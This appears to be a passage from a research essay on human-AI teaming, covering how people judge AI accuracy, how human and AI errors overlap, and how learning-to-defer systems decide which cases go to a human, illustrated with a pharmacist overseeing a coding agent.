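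In an experiment reported in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave 248 knowledge workers short descriptions of work situations, varying whether and how the worker used AI, and asked how likely they would be to seek a colleague's help afterward. People were less inclined to ask for help when the work involved AI, especially when the task was brainstorming. Chow and colleagues point out that people who ask a chatbot avoid having to admit a need to a colleague and perhaps owe them a favor.

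Because the experimenters controlled the descriptions, this is good evidence that AI use lowers people's *intention* to ask. But the colleagues were imagined, and people may act differently with real ones, who can offer help unasked or sit at the next desk. Intentions to ask were higher when colleagues could see the AI use, for example in a shared workspace. That might be an easy way for a team to keep people talking, though Chow and colleagues warn against simply making all AI use visible.

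A survey of 152 software professionals seems to point the other way. In *When AI Joins the Team!*, Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) found that people who scored higher on their measure of AI use also reported more exchanges of expertise with teammates. The standardized coefficient was about .25, so differences in AI use were associated with roughly 6 percent of the variation in those exchanges. They found no reliable link between AI use and exchanges about coordinating the work.

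However, the measure mostly covered how well developers knew which tasks to give an AI tool and where their own expertise exceeded it, rather than how much they used AI. Developers with a better directory entry for AI therefore also consulted their colleagues more. Everyone in the survey already used AI for at least about half their work, so the survey can't show what happens when a team adopts AI. Both studies can be right if AI reduces consultation on average, but less so among people who know its limits.

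The survey's result is also tentative. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well answers to questions on the same scale agree, was about .40 for the scale of exchanges with teammates, below the usual minimum of .70. Annunziata and colleagues reply that alpha underrates short scales, and they rely on another measure of reliability that does pass. They surveyed people only once, so it's also possible that teams whose members talk a lot learn to use AI more sensibly. Some of the developers described the opposite in their written answers, and one said that "most of us reach for the AI first before a teammate".

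None of these studies tested whether people still knew who knew what, so it remains a guess that people who consult AI update their directory of colleagues' knowledge less. Asking colleagues fewer questions might not make the directory worse, because if the agent answers the routine ones, the questions that still reach the engineer may be harder and reveal more about what the engineer knows. One developer in the survey said that the team's questions had become more specific for this reason. But a newcomer, who has no directory yet, would probably lose more, because asking routine questions is a natural way to learn who knows what.

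AI might also help repair the damage. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* suggests that AI systems could map expertise and show people who knows what, even in scattered teams. Sundaresan argues that manually kept directories go stale because busy people stop updating them, and has built a prototype in which employees' AI agents exchange what they have recorded. If Alice has a login problem that Bob solved three months ago, her agent queries Bob's agent and she gets his reasoning with his name on it.

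Alice now knows that Bob understands login systems, so her directory of who knows what has improved. But because nobody interrupted Bob, he hasn't learned that Alice is working on a login system. If he has since found a flaw in his old solution, he has no reason to tell her. Sundaresan leaves measuring the benefits to future work.

### How well people know what AI knows

An overseer also needs an accurate entry for the AI system itself, but people tend to overrate AI answers that come with an explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with an AI model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, much like the pharmacist looking at code.

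The researchers compared these judgments with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer, which people don't normally see. People overestimated how often the models were right, and their judgments were a less reliable guide to which answers were right than the models' internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers had the models open their explanations with words that matched their internal confidence, people overestimated the models' accuracy less and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

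The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all old by now, so the gap may be a different size for current models. The researchers also chose questions from across the range of model confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right. People could therefore have judged a model's usual accuracy fairly and still overestimated its accuracy on these questions. The choice of questions can't explain why people were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or why longer explanations swayed them.

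Mistakes of this kind can build up in a directory. Each time the pharmacist finds a long, fluent explanation of some code convincing, she may count it as another success for the agent. Unless someone later tells her the code was wrong, she will rate the agent more highly in her directory even though it hasn't improved.

Even with an accurate average for each subject, she wouldn't know which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) shows that the model's confidence is only a partial remedy. In one scenario, a model with well-calibrated confidence gets 25 percent of its answers wrong. To cut that to 5 percent by withholding its less confident answers, it has to withhold more than half of its correct ones too. Out of 100 questions, the user would receive fewer than 40 answers, about two of them wrong.

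The same paper collects measurements of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In one set of 30 combinations of model and task, the average score was 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At that score, a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 79 percent of the time. The pharmacist could use confidence to decide which answers to check first, but couldn't safely approve every answer above a certain level.

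### Why one success tells an overseer so little

People can manage with very rough directories of who knows what because human skills tend to occur together. Programmers usually learn simple things before difficult ones, and they learn related things together. Someone who has seen a colleague do the hard part of a job well can usually assume they can do the easy part. An AI system gets its abilities from its training, which needn't follow the same order. It may write several hundred lines of working code and then make a mistake with units that a first-year student would catch.

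A made-up example shows how much information an overseer loses this way. Suppose 70 of 100 human programmers can write the dosing calculator's lookup code. Of those 70, 65 would also check the laboratory's units, but only 5 of the other 30 would. If the pharmacist knows nothing about a programmer, the chance that they would check the units is 70 percent. Once she has seen them write good lookup code, it rises to 93 percent. Now suppose 70 of 100 AI systems can write the code and 70 would check the units, but the two abilities are unrelated. Seeing good code from one of these systems leaves the chance at 70 percent, so she will be far too confident if she reasons as she would about a person.

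In real AI systems the abilities are probably related to some extent, but an overseer can't assume they go together as they do in people. Hopf and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which patients will have to return to the hospital. It would probably be no use for keeping them from returning. A doctor who predicted this well would usually have some idea of what to do about it.

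Human experts also tend to show when they are leaving their field, by hesitating or saying that someone else should take a look. A listener can then immediately correct their directory of who knows what. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that ordinary AI explanations are less helpful for this. One person interviewed by Meske and colleagues complained that AI "always acts as if it knows everything, even when it doesn't".

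Some of those interviewees got around the problem by trusting AI only to improve the wording of text whose content they had already checked, and by verifying any facts it added. In effect, they sorted tasks by whether they could judge the result, so they didn't have to guess the limits of the AI's knowledge. By the same rule, the pharmacist would check the table of doses herself and take the code to the database engineer.

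## How much can be gained by dividing cases, and who should divide them?

A person and an AI system of similar accuracy can do much better together if each case goes to whichever of them would get it right. In one experiment with photographs, a perfect division would have raised accuracy from 77 percent to about 90, and a simple rule for when the AI should hand over a photograph achieved most of that gain. When people decided who should handle each photograph, the result was slightly less accurate than the AI alone. Results with language models are less encouraging. A rule based on an AI's confidence also doesn't hand over the cases where the AI is confident but wrong.

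### The most that a division can gain

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) gave the same 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects to an image classifier and to people recruited online. The AI labeled 77.0 percent of the photographs correctly, and the average person labeled 71.7 percent correctly. At least one of the two was right 89.9 percent of the time. This figure is the oracle bound, the accuracy of an imaginary judge who picks the right answer whenever either partner has it.

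Subtraction gives two more quantities, which Shi and colleagues call opportunity and risk. Opportunity is the share of cases where the human is right and the AI is wrong, here 89.9 − 77.0 = 12.9 points. Risk is the share where the AI is right and the human is wrong, here 89.9 − 71.7 = 18.2 points. On the other photographs it makes no difference who answers, because both are right (58.8 percent) or both are wrong (10.1 percent).

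Choosing between the two answers can improve on the better partner's accuracy by at most the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. The oracle bound is the share of cases that at least one partner gets right. It exceeds the better partner's accuracy by the share that only the weaker partner gets right, which is 12.9 points for the photographs.

This also means the gain can't exceed the better partner's error rate. If the agent gets 97 percent of its code right, sending exactly the right pieces to the database engineer can add at most 3 percentage points.

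The possible gain from dividing cases depends on how often the human and the AI get the same cases wrong, which can't be determined from their separate accuracies. The table keeps the accuracies at 77.0 and 71.7 percent and changes only the overlap between the errors.

| How the errors fall | Opportunity | Risk | Oracle bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same photograph | 23.0 | 28.3 | 100 |
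| Independently of each other | 16.5 | 21.8 | 93.5 |
| As in the experiment | 12.9 | 18.2 | 89.9 |
| With as much overlap as possible | 0 | 5.3 | 77.0 |

If the errors were independent, the opportunity would be the human's accuracy times the AI's error rate, 0.717 × 0.230, or 16.5 percent. The real figure is 3.6 points lower because some photographs are hard for both the human and the AI. This difference is the covariance of their errors, and Shi and colleagues show that the covariance reduces the opportunity and the risk by the same amount. In the last row, the human is wrong on every photograph that the AI gets wrong, so even a perfect division of cases gains nothing.

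### Why a person can be more useful than a second AI

The errors of a person and an AI usually overlap less than the errors of two AIs. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured this with 1,200 photographs, each shown at four levels of visual noise. In the study, 145 people sorted the pictures into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers did the same task and gave a probability for every category.

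Their method combines both partners' answers to each case. Suppose a picture shows either a dog or a bear, and the two are equally common. The AI gives bear a probability of 70 percent, which is odds of 3 to 7 for dog. The person says dog, and people this confident are right 80 percent of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1 for dog. If the two judgments are independent, their odds multiply under Bayes' rule, which gives 12 to 7 for dog, or about 63 percent. If people this confident were right only 60 percent of the time, bear would be more likely.

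Simple multiplication goes wrong when the partners make the same mistakes. If the same dark smudge makes both of them think of a bear, multiplying counts that clue twice. Steyvers and colleagues therefore estimated how strongly the partners' underlying confidence was correlated. The correlation was about .4 for a person and a classifier, about .7 for two people, and between .65 and .75 for two classifiers.

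In their theory, the strength of a partner's evidence is the distance between its scores for right and wrong labels, relative to the noise in those scores. For two equally good partners with a correlation of ρ, the combined evidence is √(2/(1 + ρ)) times as strong as either partner's alone. It is 20 percent stronger when the correlation is .4, but only 8 percent stronger when it is .7.

A person can therefore help an AI more than a second, more accurate AI would, but only if the person isn't much less accurate. Steyvers and colleagues found that the mixed pair beat both a pair of people and a pair of AIs only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy differences. With correlations of .4 and .7, their general formula implies that the weaker partner's evidence must be at least about 79 percent as strong as the stronger partner's.

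Asking people how confident they were also helped. On the noisiest pictures, adding these ratings to a simple version of the model raised the pair's accuracy from 70.7 to 72.2 percent. The gain is small, but it requires only one extra question per case.

### Who should hand over the hard cases?

Combining answers in this way requires a person to judge every case. Fügener and colleagues tested an arrangement that takes less work, in which either the person or the AI answers each photograph. They compared letting the person decide who answers with letting the AI decide.

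In their first study, in August 2018, 449 people labeled the 100 photographs, choosing from ten categories illustrated with examples. Some worked alone, while others could delegate any photograph to the AI. Those who could delegate knew the AI's overall accuracy but didn't see its answers, and they earned five cents for every correct label, whether it was theirs or the AI's.

For the third group, the researchers used a deferral rule, under which the AI hands some cases to a person. The classifier gives each label a score that serves as an estimate of the chance that the label is correct. If the highest score was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, the person's answer counted; otherwise the AI's did.

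With this rule, accuracy rose to 87.0 percent, 10.0 points above the AI alone, so the rule captured about 78 percent of the 12.9-point opportunity. The 10.0 points are a net figure, since the rule will also have passed to the person some photographs that the AI had right and the person had wrong. Only 3 of the 146 pairs scored below the AI alone, even though some of the people were poor at the task. The exact threshold mattered little, as accuracy stayed above 84 percent for any threshold between 0.65 and 0.81.

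People who could delegate reached 74.0 percent accuracy. That was a little over 2 points better than working alone, out of a possible 18.2, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .12). They would have done better, and earned about 15 cents more, by delegating every photograph.

### Why people delegated badly

Fügener and colleagues considered three explanations. People might not know a good rule for delegating, might not want to use the AI, or might not know which photographs they would get wrong. The last would be a failure of metaknowledge about oneself.

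A second study, with 453 people, was designed to tell these apart. Everyone rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised another group to delegate every photograph they rated below 4, and automatically delegated those photographs for a third group.

| Group | Photographs delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
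| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People who were told the rule largely followed it, and delegated more than twice as often as those who chose freely. So reluctance to use the AI doesn't explain the poor results. But explaining the rule didn't reliably improve accuracy, and enforcing it raised accuracy only 2.7 points above free choice (p = .048). Neither group did significantly better than the AI alone.

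Fügener and colleagues concluded that people lacked metaknowledge. On the 59 easier photographs, which at least 70 percent of people had labeled correctly without help, average certainty rose with accuracy. On the 41 harder ones, people were about as sure of a photograph that hardly anyone got right as of one that most people got right, so they delegated the hard photographs more or less at random.

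However, people's certainty did contain useful information. When people in the free-choice group kept a photograph, they were right 43 percent of the time at certainty 1, 52 percent at 2, 68 percent at 3 and 87 percent at 4. They had a reasonable idea of when they were likely to be right, but it was too rough to sort the hard photographs.

The rule may also have been part of the problem. Fügener and colleagues reason that handing over a task one can't do never hurts, which is true if one is certain to fail. But at certainty 3, people were still right 68 percent of the time. Delegating those photographs helps only if the AI gets more than 68 percent of them right, and photographs that people find hard are more likely than average to be hard for the AI too.

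By a rough calculation from the published figures, the AI got only about 59 percent of the photographs it received right when the researchers enforced the rule. People answered 66.5 percent of the photographs, the AI answered the other 33.5 percent, and overall accuracy was 77.5 percent. The calculation assumes that people got 87 percent of theirs right, as the free-choice group did at certainty 4. That would account for about 58 of the 77.5 percentage points, leaving about 20 for the AI. The AI's accuracy would be higher if people overstated their certainty to avoid losing photographs, as Fügener and colleagues suspect some did.

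Good delegation therefore depends on estimating, for each case, both one's own chance of being right and the partner's. The people in the study knew only the AI's average accuracy. The deferral rule had the same weakness, since it used one average for all people and photographs, but it still worked well, probably because the classifier's scores predicted its mistakes much better than people's certainty predicted theirs.

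The pharmacist would have a similar difficulty deciding which doses to hand to the agent. She knows to hand over the code because she can't read it. The hard choices are about drugs she half remembers, because she may feel as sure of a wrong dose as of a right one.

### How far the result can be trusted

This experiment simulated the deferral. People in that group labeled all 100 photographs like everyone else, and the researchers worked out afterward which answers the rule would have used. In real work, people who receive mainly hard cases from an AI might try harder because they know the cases are difficult for the AI, or tire more quickly without easy ones in between.

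Some evidence suggests that real deferral helps too. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) describes an experiment by Patrick Hemmer and colleagues in which having an AI hand work over to people improved their performance and satisfaction, whether or not they knew the AI was doing so.

The main studies also gave people no feedback, so they had no chance to learn what they were bad at. Fügener and colleagues tested whether feedback helps in 2021 by showing 141 people the correct answer and the AI's answer after every photograph. These people delegated 12.4 percent of the photographs, compared with 12.0 percent in a group without feedback, and were no more accurate. But participants seem to have been less careful during the pandemic, when the test took place, and both groups were only about 54 percent accurate. Feedback might still help people who are paying more attention.

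The classifier, GoogLeNet Inception v3, was given the kind of picture it was trained on, which should make its scores unusually trustworthy. To test less familiar material, Fügener and colleagues lowered the resolution of the photographs. The AI's accuracy fell to 54 percent, and people got 48.1 percent right. With a threshold of 0.50, deferral still beat the AI alone by about nine percentage points. They chose this threshold by trying many on the same data, but every threshold below 0.95 beat both the AI alone and people alone.

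Work with language models supports the idea that people and AI make different mistakes, which makes it useful to combine their judgments. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a test in which human experts and three versions of Llama 2 picked which of two versions of a neuroscience abstract had the real results. The models were somewhat more accurate than the experts, but adding a person still improved every team of models, and pairing a model with a person worked better than pairing it with another model. When the researchers ignored how confident each partner was, teams with a person no longer did reliably better.

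Yáñez and colleagues avoided the strongest models because a much better partner may leave the person with nothing to add. Llama 2 is now very old, so their result doesn't show that people would improve a current model's answers on the same test. In medicine, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a similar benefit. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups that included both people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI systems alone. In both studies, people judged the cases and the researchers combined the answers, so neither tested whether an AI can choose which cases a person should see.

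That choice has proved harder for language models than it was for the image classifier. On safety-related questions, Shi and colleagues found an opportunity of 12.7 points, almost the same as for the photographs, but their best routing rule averaged 0.3 points below the better partner. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well.

Asking a model to decide which cases to pass on may be worse than applying a rule to its confidence. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), language models played a game in which they could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. They sometimes reasoned their way to one choice and then made the other. The paper suggests that recognizing one's own uncertainty and acting sensibly on it may be separate abilities. The image classifier in Fügener and colleagues' study needed only to recognize its uncertainty,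 because the researchers had written the rule for acting on it.

### When people have the last word

In most studies of people working with AI, the person sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision, so the person divides the cases. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. More than 95 percent of the systems in those experiments worked this way.

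On average, the person and the AI together did slightly worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was −0.23 standard deviations, measured as Hedges' g (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than people working alone by 0.64, although Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals had favored studies showing such a gain.

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when an AI is more accurate than unaided people, a person can outperform them by always following its advice. This makes beating unaided people an easy test, and it raises the question of why a person should take part at all, apart from ethical and legal reasons.

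The results varied widely and depended most on which partner was better alone. The combination beat both partners when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that the meta-analysis describes, people classified birds with 81 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. For spotting fake hotel reviews, people reached 55 percent and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 69 percent.

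Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That fits the studies by Fügener and colleagues, where people were worst at judging their own answers on the hardest photographs. But a simpler explanation is that people who keep the final decision usually do a little better with the AI's advice than they do alone. That small gain is enough to beat both partners' solo performance if the person was already better than the AI, but not if the AI was far ahead. The pattern could then appear even if skilled people were no better at deciding when to trust the AI.

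Results also differed by kind of task. There was a loss when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) and a gain when it was to create something, such as text or images (g = 0.19). The gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically reliable. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no reliable difference on average.

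The explanations may have failed because people had little chance to learn how to use them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found only 10 in which participants were told the correct answers as they went along. Typical participants had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice.

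When people had explanations but no feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they had both, it tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This could be why feedback did not help the people labeling photographs in 2021, who saw the AI's answers but no explanations. None of the experiments assigned some people to get feedback and others to go without it, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

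There is less evidence about recent language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies of clinicians using them. Only two allowed a pooled estimate of diagnostic accuracy, and its confidence interval included both large harm and large benefit. In studies that also tested the AI alone, adding a clinician did not always improve the results.

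This evidence is a good reason to doubt that people divide cases well when they see an AI's answer and make the final decision. It is much weaker support for letting the AI divide them, because few of the experiments tested that.

### Cases that no person sees

Fügener and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI decide when to defer reduces human control, because the AI refers a case to a person only when its rule calls for it. If an AI agent decides which doses a pharmacist sees, she helps with the difficult cases it refers to her but no longer checks its work as a whole.

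A deferral rule based on confidence sends the pharmacist the cases where the agent is unsure. The agent keeps the cases it gets wrong with high confidence, and Shi and colleagues warn that these mistakes may never reach human review. The units error is of this kind, because misreading the number need not make the agent less confident. The agent might send the pharmacist a dozen odd abbreviations and still recommend a full dose for a patient with failing kidneys.

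The pair's average accuracy can also hide how serious its errors are. Opportunity and risk count every case equally. Suppose that in 1,000 recommendations the pharmacist would correct two fatal overdoses but introduce ten harmless rounding errors. Judged by accuracy alone, she should not check the recommendations, but any hospital would want her to. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where including people who prevent rare but very serious errors may be worthwhile even if the AI is more accurate on average. They suggest measuring performance by both the likelihood of errors and the harm they cause.

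If one of the unseen recommendations harms a patient, it seems unfair to hold the pharmacist responsible for a judgment she never had the chance to make. The agent can't take responsibility in her place. But whoever chose the deferral rule and its threshold can reasonably answer for how the rule performs, including on the cases it doesn't send to a human. The hospital would have to name that person before it started using the rule. If it had the pharmacist sign for everything instead, her signature would wrongly suggest that she had checked the unseen recommendations.

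Whoever is responsible for the deferral rule needs to know how often the agent is wrong on the cases it keeps, and reviewing the deferred cases doesn't reveal this. Suppose the agent defers 200 of 1,000 recommendations and keeps 800, of which 16 are wrong. If the pharmacist checks 50 of the 800 at random, her sample has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one error. If she checks 150, the chance is about 96 percent. These checks take up some of the time that deferral was supposed to save, and they work only if she can recognize the errors.

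The hospital could also decide in advance that certain cases always go to a person, and use the agent's confidence to divide only the rest. The pharmacist might check every dose for a patient with severe kidney disease, and the database engineer every change to the laboratory feed. Under such a rule, the engineer would have caught the units error if they had looked at the feed, and it would have been clear that looking was their job. It is still uncertain whether fixed divisions also improve accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The average gain over the better partner was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

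## How does an AI system decide when to defer to a person?

The simplest rule is to defer whenever the system's confidence falls below a fixed level. Under a better rule, the system also estimates how likely a particular person is to be right about the case, and defers only when asking that person is worthwhile. Researchers have developed ways to train such rules, including ones for choosing among several people. But most of these methods assume that people perform equally well whether or not they know an AI has passed them the case, and experiments suggest otherwise. The rules also fail when a system is confident but wrong.

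### A threshold on confidence

In selective prediction, a system answers some cases and leaves the rest unanswered. Research on this goes back to a 1970 paper by C. Chow. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and always *c* for withholding an answer. The system should then answer only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.3, it should answer when it is at least 70 percent sure, because below that level the expected penalty for answering is more than 0.3. Some designers instead fix the share of cases the system may leave unanswered and set the threshold to match.

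This rule doesn't depend on who takes the withheld cases. When Fügener and colleagues had an image classifier hand photographs to people, they in effect set *c* to the average person's error rate for every photograph. That is reasonable if people are about equally good at all the cases. The pharmacist is very good at doses and can't read code, so an average of her error rates on the two would be wrong for both.

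### Comparing the model with this person

David Madras and two colleagues introduced learning to defer in 2018, in which a model takes account of the person who receives its difficult cases. In 2019, Maithra Raghu and colleagues proposed estimating how reliable the model and the expert are on each case and comparing the estimates. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, then formulated the problem in a way that many later papers have used.

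Their system has two parts. A classifier, *h*, proposes an answer to each case, and a rejector, *r*, decides whose answer counts. If *r* is 0, the classifier's answer counts, and if *r* is 1, the person's does. The system learns from past cases for which the researchers have the details (*x*), the correct answer (*y*) and the answer that the person gave (*m*). The objective is to make this quantity as small as possible:

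L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Each 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E means the average over all cases. The formula therefore gives the pair's error rate, counting the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the person's mistakes on the cases it passes to her.

If asking about a case also has a cost, *c*(*x*), the optimal rule is to defer when

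P(person is right | x) − c(x) > P(model is right | x).

Both probabilities are for cases that look like this one to the system. The person may have other information, for example from talking to the patient, but to apply the rule, the system needs only her accuracy on such cases, not the information itself.

Suppose each question to the pharmacist carries a penalty of 0.05, and each wrong answer a penalty of 1. The agent is 60 percent likely to be right about a dose, and equally likely to be right about whether a change to the code is safe. The pharmacist is 75 percent likely to be right about the dose but only 55 percent likely to be right about the code, which is little better than guessing.

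| Case | Model | Overseer | Overseer less cost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Defer |
| Code | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Don't defer |

A threshold on the model's confidence has to treat the dose and code questions alike. If the agent defers both, the expected number of right answers, minus a penalty for asking, is 0.70 + 0.50 = 1.20. If it keeps both, the total is 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20, so no threshold improves the result. Deferring only the dose question gives 0.70 + 0.60 = 1.30. The agent can make that choice only because its directory entry for the pharmacist is specific enough to distinguish doses from code.

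Mozannar and Sontag's general version of the objective can also penalize some mistakes more than others, such as a fatal overdose more than a rounding error, whereas plain accuracy counts all mistakes equally.

### Training the rule

This objective is hard to train on directly. A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its internal numbers, each in a direction that reduces the loss, the quantity it is trained to minimize. But a small adjustment usually changes no decisions, so the error count stays the same and can't be used to find the better direction. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity used in place of the error count.

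Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating deferral as one more possible answer. If a question has ten possible labels, the network produces eleven scores and converts them into positive shares that add up to 1. For a single case, the loss is

−log(share of the correct label) − log(share of "defer"), with the second term included only if the person was right.

Each term in the loss is large when its share is small, so training raises the shares that appear in the loss. The correct label's share always appears, but the share for deferring appears only when the person was right, in which case the two compete.

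Over many similar cases, the best possible share for each label is the chance that the label is correct, divided by 1 plus the chance that the person is right. The best possible share for deferral is the chance that the person is right, divided by the same number. For the dose, leaving out the cost of asking, the model's best label gets 0.60/1.75, or 0.34, and deferral gets 0.75/1.75, or 0.43, so the system defers. For the code, the label gets 0.60/1.55, or 0.39, and deferral gets 0.55/1.55, or 0.35, so the system doesn't defer. Dividing the chances by the same number doesn't change which is larger, so a network that minimizes the surrogate perfectly makes the same decisions as the optimal rule, a property called consistency.

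Consistency is a guarantee about an ideal network that can represent any rule. A real network may be able to represent only some rules, and training it with the surrogate can then produce a poor rule even when a perfect one is among them. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proposed a surrogate that avoids this problem but left open whether it was also consistent. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) looked for a loss with both properties.

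Training the classifier and the rejector together also lets the classifier focus on the cases that won't be deferred to a person. Suppose a simple model can't learn to handle both common and rare drugs, and the pharmacist is always right about the common ones. A model trained with her answers can leave the common drugs to her and specialize in the rare ones, while a model trained without them will be fitted to both and may do badly on each.

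Mozannar and Sontag compared this joint training with Raghu's approach, which trains the classifier separately. In simulations of the kind just described, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average. On a standard set of small photographs, with only 2,000 training examples, it reached 70.1 percent accuracy, against 62.3 percent for separate training. But in classifying offensive tweets, the two methods did about equally well. The experts in all these tests were simulated. The benefit also seems to depend on the model or the data being limited, so a large model with plenty of data may gain less.

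Learning to defer also needs a record of the person's answers, and experts' time is expensive. Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to use fewer human answers. They had 50,000 photographs with correct labels but no human answers, and about 5,000 with both. They trained a model on the smaller set to predict when a typical person would be wrong, then used its predictions to fill in the larger set. The resulting team was 96.3 percent accurate, compared with 95.1 percent for the separate approach. The method can work with fewer answers because it needs to predict only whether the person is right, not which answer she would give. Still, 5,000 answers is far more than a hospital would have from one pharmacist, especially about code that she rarely reviews.

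### Several experts and limited time

When several people are available, the system should subtract a penalty for asking from each person's chance of being right, then give the case to the person with the highest result, or keep it if the model's own chance is higher. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) developed surrogate losses for this problem, with guarantees about how well they approximate the real objective.

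Adding experts can make training worse, however. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, traced this to treating each expert as an extra label. In the simplest extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, every expert who was right about a case adds a term. If six out of eight experts were right, that case counts seven times as much in training as it would in an ordinary classifier. Such cases are usually easy, so training concentrates on the cases where it matters least who answers.

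The shares also shrink as overseers are added. With eight overseers, each with a 75 percent chance of being right about the dose, the model's label would get a share of 0.60/7 = 0.09 and each overseer would get 0.75/7 = 0.11. The right decision is the same as with one overseer, but the gap between the shares falls from about 0.09 to about 0.02, which is harder to learn from limited data.

One attempted fix, also from 2026, gives credit for each case only to the correct expert whose score is already highest. This keeps the number of experts from inflating a case's weight, but training then lowers the scores of the other experts who were right. If a kidney specialist agrees with a general pharmacist on routine cases, her score could fall so far that the system stops sending her the rare cases that only she gets right.

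Montreuil and colleagues instead give each expert a separate score that estimates that person's chance of being right, so raising one expert's score doesn't lower another's. In effect, the system keeps a directory with one entry per person. In their tests on simulated data and three standard datasets, this was the only method that stayed stable as they added experts, kept rare specialists in use and always improved on the model alone. These benchmark tests don't show how well the method would work with the few, uneven records of a real team. The method also assumes a fixed set of experts, while *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with a set that varies.

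Even with perfect estimates, sending each case to the best person could overwhelm someone who is only slightly better than her colleagues. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes an objective in which the penalty for deferring depends on both the case and the expert. A hospital could use this to raise the penalty for asking the kidney specialist as her queue gets longer, so that routine cases go to somebody else.

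A system can also protect people's time by limiting how many cases it defers. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, did this for photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Most of the photographs contain no animals. They chose the range of model scores that gave the highest accuracy while deferring about 1 percent of the photographs. They estimated that people would have about 3 hours of work a month, instead of about 302 if they looked at every photograph.

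When time is short, the system should defer the cases where the person improves most on the model, which may not be the cases where the model is least confident. Suppose a pharmacist has time for one more case. On the first case available, the model has a 50 percent chance of being right and she has 52 percent. On the second, the model has a 60 percent chance and she has 75 percent. A confidence threshold would send her the first case, where she adds 2 percentage points, instead of the second, where she adds 15.

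### A test on medical images

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a deferral system tested on mammograms and chest X-rays. The work appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. Hospitals often can't modify the diagnostic AI they buy, so CoDoC uses only the AI's confidence score. It uses past cases with known outcomes to estimate the scores at which clinicians did better than the AI, and it defers new cases with those scores to clinicians. It smooths the estimates so that a few unusual cases don't determine the rule.

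The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two people normally read each mammogram and a third opinion may settle disagreements. When CoDoC decided which mammograms needed this process, human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The process correctly cleared 96.9 percent of women without cancer, up from 96.1 percent, and found about as many cancers as before. The paper describes this as 25 percent fewer false alarms, although the percentages in the 2022 version imply a drop of about 20 percent.

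CoDoC learned about clinicians in general rather than as individuals, but it still improved on every reader in a group whose decisions it hadn't trained on. Mammogram readers are all trained in the same task, so a single description of their expertise may be accurate enough. A single description covering both a pharmacist and a database engineer would be nearly useless.

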